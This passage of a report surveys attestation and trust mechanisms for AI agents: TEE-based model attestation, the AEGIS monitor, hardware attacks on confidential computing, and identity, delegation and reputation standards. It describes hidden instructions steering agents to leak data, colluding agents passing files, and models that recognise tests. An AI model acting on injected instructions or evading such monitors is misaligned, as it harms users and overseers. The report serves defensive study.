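chance of getting at least one clean certificate. Imamura's remedy is for the family to prescribe the audit in advance instead of accepting whatever arrives. For random tests, the family should also choose the random numbers, or the agency can repeat the prescribed audit until it passes.

#### What exists so far

Imamura's prototype implements the auditor's half of the scheme. It loads a Python script into an SGX enclave, checks the syntax, scans for common security mistakes with a tool called Bandit, and produces a signed report of the results. Imamura reports no timings and did not build the full chain from source code to a running agent. Intel plans to phase out SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but the design would work equally well on TDX.

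Cryptographers can prove some facts about secret code mathematically, without trusting any hardware. Imamura considers such proofs impractical for work as heavy as building or fuzzing a program. Existing tools run almost unchanged inside a TEE, but the family has to trust the chip.

### Properties of a model

For an agent built on a language model, the weights matter at least as much as the code. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attests facts about a model's history and use: which data it was trained on, how it was fine-tuned or compressed, how it scored on a test, and which model produced a given answer. The prototype combines an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor that can also attest its own state.

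The attestation for a test contains hashes of the weights, the test questions and the score. The attestation for an answer contains hashes of the weights, the request and the answer. If the weIghts' hashes match, the same model took the test and gave the answer. The family could then connect a laboratory's test in March to a booking in June, at least as far as the weights are concerned. Rounding can still make identical weights give slightly different answers on different machines.

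Training data was the hardest part to attest. A data set may be too large for the protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could swap records after the system has measured them. Training also reads the records in random order, and an ordinary hash would come out differently every time. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record $d_i$ together with its position $i$ at the moment it reads it, and multiplies the results modulo a large prime $q$:

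$$H = \prod_i h(d_i, i) \bmod q.$$

A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so reading the records in any order gives the same $H$. Replacing a record or moving it to another position changes $H$.

The extra time varied widely between tasks. For the tasks in the table that read a data set, the data stayed on disk.

| Task | Time in the TEE alone | Time with PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| **Train the small model GPT-2** | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
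| **Fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B** | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| **Test Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge** | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| **Prepare a small set of texts** | 236 seconds | 379 seconds |
| **Single answers from Llama 3.1 8B** | 15 seconds | 43 seconds |
| **A session of 50 prompts** | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |

Hashing the model's 15 gigabytes of weights took most of the extra time in the last two rows. It takes about as long for one question as for fifty, so the agency would do better to attest a whole conversation at once.

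Chantasantitam and colleagues also used a software tool to verify that their protocol is secure under its assumptions. The protocol guarantees that the reported operation took place on the reported inputs. It does not establish whether a high score on the test predicts how the model will handle hotel bookings, and a model that recognizes the test will still get a genuine certificate.

A model's attestation leaves out the agent's tools and the code around the model, which often come from other companies. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that combines the hashes of the agent's code, its model, any add-on weights and its tools into a single attested identity. Omega also checks the agent's actions against a written policy that the agent can't change. Starting a separate protected virtual machine for each agent would take about 18 seconds,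 so Omega runs many agents in one and measures only the parts that differ. The combined identity still changes whenever any supplier updates a component, and Omega treats a component as well behaved once it has passed validation.

### Attesting actions

An agent can start following someone else's instructions without being modified. If a malicious email gets the agency's agent to collect passport numbers, the hashes of its code and weights stay the same.

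*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) studies this problem on the shared supercomputers that scientists use. An agent there runs with all of its user's permissions. A hidden instruction in a data file can lead it to send confidential data out through its normal encrypted connection to the language model, which looks like ordinary work from the outside. The paper's system, AEGIS, therefore attests whether the agent's observed actions stay within its authorized job.

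In AEGIS, each job comes with a signed profile listing the files the agent may read, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may use and the amount of data it may send. Users can write the profile themselves, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the task. A monitor in the operating system records the agent's file accesses, network connections and program launches. Once a second, the monitor sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares the summary with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts off its access to shared files, suspends the job, or ends the job and cancels the agent's credentials.

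The verifier also compares agents with each other. If one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterward, they may be passing data in a way that neither agent's record would show on its own.

Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack: hidden instructions in shared data, hidden instructions left by another user's job on the same machine, a compromised tool, and two agents working together. AEGIS detected each kind in all three trials, while the best conventional defense in the comparison caught two of the four. The verifier used less than 0.06% of the processor's time. In a separate experiment with recorded attacks, AEGIS caught the compromised tool only with an optional list of known attack phrases, which is off by default.

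The median delay before detection was about 500 milliseconds because AEGIS reports once a second and the researchers launched each attack in the middle of an interval. With reports every ten seconds, the delay was five seconds. Before detection, the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is enough to leak a passport number but only a tiny part of a scientific data set. AEGIS limits the damage after a violation, whereas the Airlock blocks the action beforehand.

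AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions in six workflows. By the 3/$n$ rule, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. Li and colleagues caution that false alarms remain possible.

They also stress that the guarantee is only as good as the profile. "Attestation" also has a weaker meaning here, because the signature comes from monitoring software, and Li and colleagues assume that this software, the operating system's core and the job scheduler are all trustworthy. That suits a computing center that wants to supervise its users' agents. If the agency ran AEGIS on its own computers, the family would have to take the agency's word unless hardware also attested the monitor.

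### Attacks on the hardware

Hardware attestation depends on the signing key staying secret and on the chip measuring the right thing. Someone who can forge a report can put any measurement in it, and the report will still pass all four steps of the check. Over the past year or so, researchers have repeatedly broken these protections on Intel and AMD processors.

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the keys that sign attestation reports by attaching a device to a server's memory. Imamura puts the cost of the equipment at under a thousand dollars. Earlier attacks like this worked only on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail also worked against TDX and SEV-SNP, which protect virtual machines. SecurityWeek reports that it broke attestation for NVIDIA's graphics processors too, because that attestation relies on the same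 virtual machines, and a system like PAL\*M depends on both the virtual machines and the graphics processors.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no countermeasures because SEV-SNP is not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states the same position. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory, and added that protecting software against it would probably be expensive.

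*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a cheaper, smaller device that an attacker can install in minutes. It makes a server's memory silently lose new data, so the processor keeps using old data. The encryption keeps the data secret but doesn't show whether it is current. On TDX, the researchers used this to forge attestation reports. The attacker also needs control of the server's software (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026), but a company that owns the server already has that.

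So the agency shouldn't host the Airlock, even though the theory allows it, because it would have a motive to cheat and the server in its own building. Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the builder and the auditor, and suggests large cloud providers, whose data centers are hard for either side to enter. The same reasoning applies to the Airlock.

A neutral data center helps less against attacks that need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's system. Whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, can read and change protected memory and forge valid attestation reports. In a cloud data center, the provider controls the hypervisor, and TEEs exist so that customers don't have to trust the provider. *SKYFALL* presents another software attack, which leaks data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

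Attestation also has a weakness when programs use it over a network. Haldar and colleagues warned in 2004 that a machine could pass the check with one program and then communicate using another, unless the check also produced a secret shared by both sides. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a related problem in current protocols. A customer can verify a genuine server and still send encrypted data to a compromised one, because the attestation report identifies the software but not the machine's location. The researchers examined seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and none prevented this. The affected products include the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

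When a manufacturer can repair a flaw, it updates the chip's built-in software and revokes the vulnerable version. Certificates issued under that version, including those from honest audits, then fail the check. Imamura points out that the developer has to rerun the audit on a repaired machine and rebuild the program. If the rebuilt program has a different measurement, the developer has to replace the running program, even though the source code hasn't changed.

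## What agents from different companies can check today

Audits, proofs and behavioral contracts all take preparation, so two agents that have just met must rely on evidence that their companies have already set up. In late 2026, much of that evidence would come from standards that are less than a year old or still in draft.

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a new research centre, gives an example of two companies' agents meeting. A manufacturer's purchasing agent needs a supplier for a component and gets a reply from the agent of a company the manufacturer has never dealt with. The supplier's agent claims that the company meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable, but the records that could confirm this are confidential.

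Suppose the order is worth 50,000 euros. The purchasing agent needs to check who the supplier is, whether the supplier's agent has the authority to make the offer, what software that agent runs, and how it will behave once the manufacturer commits.

### The supplier's name

Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, propose tying an agent's identity to an internet domain. Registration takes four steps:

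1. The supplier submits a domain, a version number, the agent's address and a public key, for example for version 1.4.0 at sales.supplier.example.
2. A registrar checks that the supplier controls the domain, for instance by asking it to publish a test value there.
3. The supplier receives two certificates. One covers the domain and can stay the same through software updates, while the other covers only version 1.4.0.
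4. The registrar enters the registration in a public log, whose structure lets anyone detect a deleted or altered entry.

When the agents meet, the supplier's agent proves that it holds the matching private key. The purchasing agent can check only the certificates (Bronze), also compare them with the domain's own records (Silver), or do both and look up the log entry (Gold). If everything matches, somebody in control of the domain registered the supplier's agent. This establishes the agent's identity, and the registrar, the certificate authorities and the log's operator vouch for it.

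A fraudster who registers a look-alike domain would pass the same checks. A supplier can add a Legal Entity Identifier (an international code for companies) or a certificate that names its organization, but both are optional. They matter most with an unknown supplier, because the manufacturer has no earlier correspondence showing the right domain.

The supplier declares the agent's version number. ANS requires a new registration after every change to the software, but the minimum registration contains no hash of the code or the model. ANS also provides for a monitor that compares the domain's records and the agent's published description with the log. If a supplier replaced its model without registering the change, the agent would still appear as version 1.4.0.

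In June, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it intended to launch ANS and said users could verify an agent's permissions and whether its code had changed. Courtney and colleagues claim only that ANS proves "which version was declared and when". According to the project's own website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, applications decide what an agent may do.

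Developers can already run ANS, although the website still describes the specifications as drafts. According to It's FOSS, the domain registrar GoDaddy had a working service months before the June announcement. Open Source Watch, a newsletter, called ANS "more of a roadmap than reality". It is unclear how many companies use ANS, so the purchasing agent can't assume that an unknown supplier is registered.

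### Authority to make the deal

Even a genuine agent of the supplier may have no authority to offer a 20% discount. The supplier has the same worry about the purchasing agent, which might not be allowed to spend 50,000 euros.

A delegation credential is a company's signed statement of what its own agent is authorized to do. For example, a manufacturer might state that the agent with a certain key may order components for up to 50,000 euros until the end of March. The supplier's agent checks the signature, the limits and whether the manufacturer has revoked the credential.

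KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) is a proposed standard for such credentials. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels. The first works with the login systems that companies already use, the second adds signed delegation and revocation, and the third adds permanent audit records and manages credentials from issue to expiry. The identity company Vouched donated the framework in March 2026, and a task force is still refining it and building prototypes. In early demonstrations, agents bought goods for consumers while the seller verified the agent, the buyer and the agent's permission to buy.

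Payment companies are further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay already supports purchases by AI agents, according to *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026) by Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards. Google and Mastercard have also published frameworks for proving what a customer authorized. But Shikiar thinks there is still no settled way for everyone in a transaction to confirm an agent's authority.

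An agent with a valid credential can also exceed its spending limit without any single seller noticing. If the purchasing agent shows its 50,000-euro credential to two suppliers and orders parts for 40,000 euros from each, each supplier sees an order within the limit, although the orders total 80,000 euros. Somebody has to keep a running total across all sellers to catch this.

Delegation gets harder to verify when agents hire other agents. If the purchasing agent passes the shipping to a freight agent, the freight agent should get a smaller budget and fewer permissions than the purchasing agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and regulation, found no deployed standard for verifying such a chain of delegation. OAuth 2.0, which many websites use to give apps limited access to an account, handles one delegation well but not several in a row.

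### The list of skills

In Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent has an agent card, a file that describes its skills and how to reach it. The supplier's card might list "quote prices for machined parts" and "track deliveries".

The supplier writes this card, so nobody else vouches for the skills it lists. Signing the card digitally reveals any later change but doesn't show that the agent can do what the card advertises. Otsuka and colleagues note that A2A leaves identity and authorization to other protocols. ANS can put a hash of the agent's description in its public log, which would help the manufacturer if the supplier later denied advertising a skill.

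The purchasing agent can learn more about some skills by running a small trial. For example, it could ask for a quote on a part whose market price it knows, though a good quote wouldn't show that the factory delivers on time.

### A record of what ran

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a common format for signed records of how an agent ran, backed by hardware attestation. The purchasing agent can learn something about the supplier's software from these records.

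*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes a program that produces these records. The program sits between an agent and its tools, inside a trusted execution environment, and handles calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. It checks each call against a written policy, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of the data. It issues a signed record at the end of a session, or after each call if the operator prefers.

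The sample record in *TRACE v0.1*, the project's page from June 2026, has these fields:

| Field | Content | What a verifier may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Profile and time** | Version of the format; time of issue | How to read the record and how old it is |
| **Subject** | Name of the running agent | Which agent the record is about |
| **Model** | Provider, name, version, hash of the weights | Which model the operator declares |
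| **Runtime** | Type of chip; measurement of the software | Which software started in the protected environment |
| **Policy** | Hash, version and enforcement setting | Which rules applied, and whether the setting was "enforce" |
| **Data class** | A label such as "confidential" | How the operator classified the data |
| **Tool transcript** | Hash of the list of calls; number of calls | Whether a list that the supplier shows later is the original |
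| **Build provenance** | Build system, security level and hash | Where the software came from |
| **Appraisal** | Result and name of the party that checked the evidence | Whether that party accepted it, and under which policy |
| **Transparency** | Reference to an entry in a public log | Where to look for a public trace of the record |
| **Key** | A public key | Whether the agent presenting the record holds the matching private key |

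The model field deserves the most caution. The sample names Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights Anthropic doesn't release, so a supplier using that model can't compute the hash on its own. According to Siddique, a record today covers only the tools called, the policy's decision on each call, and the policy that was loaded. The attestation doesn't cover the tools' own software either. If the supplier's agent asks a stock database whether 500 parts are available, the record can show the request but can't establish that the answer was correct.

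The policy field identifies the rules but doesn't show whether they are adequate. A supplier could enforce a policy that permits everything and still get a valid record. The purchasing agent therefore needs the text of the policy or an assessment from someone who has read it. The same applies to the list of tool calls.

An agent's own signed log would be weaker evidence than a TRACE record. If the supplier secretly switched models, its software could keep producing correctly signed entries that name the old one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such a log to an aircraft crew's logbook, and hardware evidence to a sealed flight recorder.

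Sokolov links an agent's logged result to its model by having a security chip sign a hash of the result, a fresh random number and a measurement that represents the model. In a small test, the check accepted an unchanged system and detected a different model measurement, a replayed report and a forged result. The chip was emulated in software and the model measurement was a stand-in, so the test shows that the protocol works but not how secure it would be on real hardware.

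TRACE is a developer preview, and its format may change before version 1.0. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026) in August. The package was downloaded nearly 135,000 times in the first ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of companies using TRACE can't be inferred from this figure.

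Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, proposes keeping the format open while companies charge for vouching for records at scale. He concedes that this could concentrate trust in a few companies.

### The factory behind the offer

Even a complete TRACE record contains nothing about the component's alloy. CCTI points out that human auditors currently check such claims, which is slow and expensive when agents negotiate with many suppliers.

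CCTI wants to replace some of that work with two kinds of cryptographic evidence. Attestations would tie data to its source, and further proofs would combine the data into a conclusion without revealing it. Suppose the supplier's electricity meter signs twelve monthly readings $e_1, \ldots, e_{12}$ in kilowatt-hours, producing one kilowatt-hour emits $f$ kilograms of carbon dioxide, and the factory made $n$ parts. The supplier could then prove that

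$$\frac{f\,(e_1 + \cdots + e_{12})}{n} \le 2,$$

meaning that electricity accounts for at most 2 kilograms per part, while keeping the readings and the number of parts secret.

The proof would still be valid if half the machines ran on a different meter, or if the supplier had counted defective parts in $n$. The trusted base therefore includes whoever installed the meter and whoever counted the parts. A confirmed hotel booking in a proof-carrying contract has the same problem, because a proof can only start from what somebody recorded.

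None of this is available to the purchasing agent yet. CCTI announced its launch on 9 November 2026, with a £2.4 million grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The centre has set out to explore the hypothesis that such proofs would let agents reach agreements they otherwise couldn't.

### Knowing who an agent is and knowing how it will act

The supplier's agent could pass every available check and still promise a delivery date that the factory can't meet. More generally, Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential verifying what an agent is can't guarantee how it will behave.

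An agent's name and registered version stay the same even when its language model's answers vary randomly or its input contains a malicious instruction. According to the survey, an attacker can also steal an agent's credentials without tampering with the model.

Otsuka and colleagues also distinguish several things that people call an agent's identity, including the model, the agent built from it with particular instructions and tools, and each running copy of that agent, of which there may be thousands. Standards for identifying a running copy are the most mature. They can show that the process at the other end of a connection is trusted, but they don't guarantee what it will do next. No standard in the survey covers an agent's identity from registration to accountability for its actions, and the researchers argue that more engineering alone won't close the gaps.

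Governments have not filled these gaps either. According to the survey, as of April 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a concept paper on agent identity with five focus areas but no guidance on implementation. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had started an agent standards initiative in February. Singapore had issued a governance framework for agents, and the European Union's digital identity wallets were meant for citizens.

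Courtney and colleagues read Article 50 of the EU's AI Act as a step toward mandatory identity for agents. That reading seems strained when two agents deal with each other, because the article protects people who deal with an AI.

### Liability and escrow

If the manufacturer can't predict the supplier's behavior, it can try to make bad behavior unprofitable. Suppose the supplier would save $g$ by cheating, the manufacturer would discover and prove it with probability $d$, and the supplier would then have to pay $F$. Cheating doesn't pay if

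$$d F > g.$$

A cheaper alloy might save the supplier 4,000 euros. If the manufacturer has a 40% chance of proving the substitution, the penalty has to exceed 10,000 euros.

Identity is useful here because the manufacturer has to know which company to sue, even though it does not help predict an agent's behavior. Signed records can raise $d$ when the dispute is about what an agent did or promised. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a draft format for signed records of an agent's messages and tool calls, which could settle what the supplier's agent offered.

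Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. The two companies could agree in advance that each is responsible for its own agent, but having just met, they would first need to negotiate a contract.

A penalty also deters a supplier only if the supplier can pay it. The *Trust Index Open Specification* (2026), a companion to ANS, therefore scores an agent's solvency as well as its integrity, identity, behavior and safety, each from 0 to 100. In its example, an agent refuses to pay $50,000 to a recipient that scores 95 for identity but 12 for solvency. The evidence for solvency can include insurance, payment history, or a proof that shows the agent controls enough money without revealing how much.

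Escrow requires less trust in the supplier's finances. A third party holds the 50,000 euros and releases them when the parts pass inspection, much as the Airlock releases a fee on proof that the work is done. Both sides have to accept the inspector, because a dishonest manufacturer doing its own inspection could reject good parts. Escrow covers only the price, so if a late delivery stops an assembly line and costs the manufacturer 200,000 euros, the manufacturer gets back only the 50,000.

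### Reputation across versions

A good record with other customers is evidence of how an agent behaves, and the supplier has a reason to protect that record. ANS lets the record build up under the domain, so it carries over when the software is updated.

A new version can therefore get credit for an older version's record. Suppose version 1.4.0 completed 1,000 orders without a dispute. The 3/$n$ rule puts the upper limit on its dispute rate at about 0.3% for similar orders. The supplier then registers version 1.5.0, which runs on a different model. After 20 orders without a dispute, the upper limit for the new version alone is about 14%, but the domain shows 1,020 orders without a dispute.

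Resetting the record at every update would also make an honest supplier lose its good record after each small correction, which would discourage updates, as attestation by hash does. A dishonest supplier could erase a bad record by releasing a new version. Past conduct is also relevant to the next version because the supplier chooses and tests each one.

Under the *Trust Index Open Specification*, reputation accumulates on the domain, but a rating provider must also score every active version separately. The log links each version to its predecessor, so the purchasing agent could use the company's full history to judge whether the company settles disputes, and the current version's record to judge how often disputes arise. Each provider decides how much weight to give each record, so two providers may score the same agent differently.

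The specification is stricter about a change of owner than about a change of model. If the registrar detects that a domain has been sold, it revokes the old registration, and the buyer can't take over its reputation. No such check happens when a supplier keeps its domain but replaces its model without registering a new version.

A patient supplier can also manipulate its ratings. It could fill 200 orders of 100 euros perfectly and then cheat on one worth 50,000. A dispute rate that counts every order equally would still be only 0.5%. Disputes must fade from the score more slowly than good signals, but this only helps later customers. The manufacturer can limit its losses with an unfamiliar supplier by starting with a small order and raising the amount only as the current version builds its own record.
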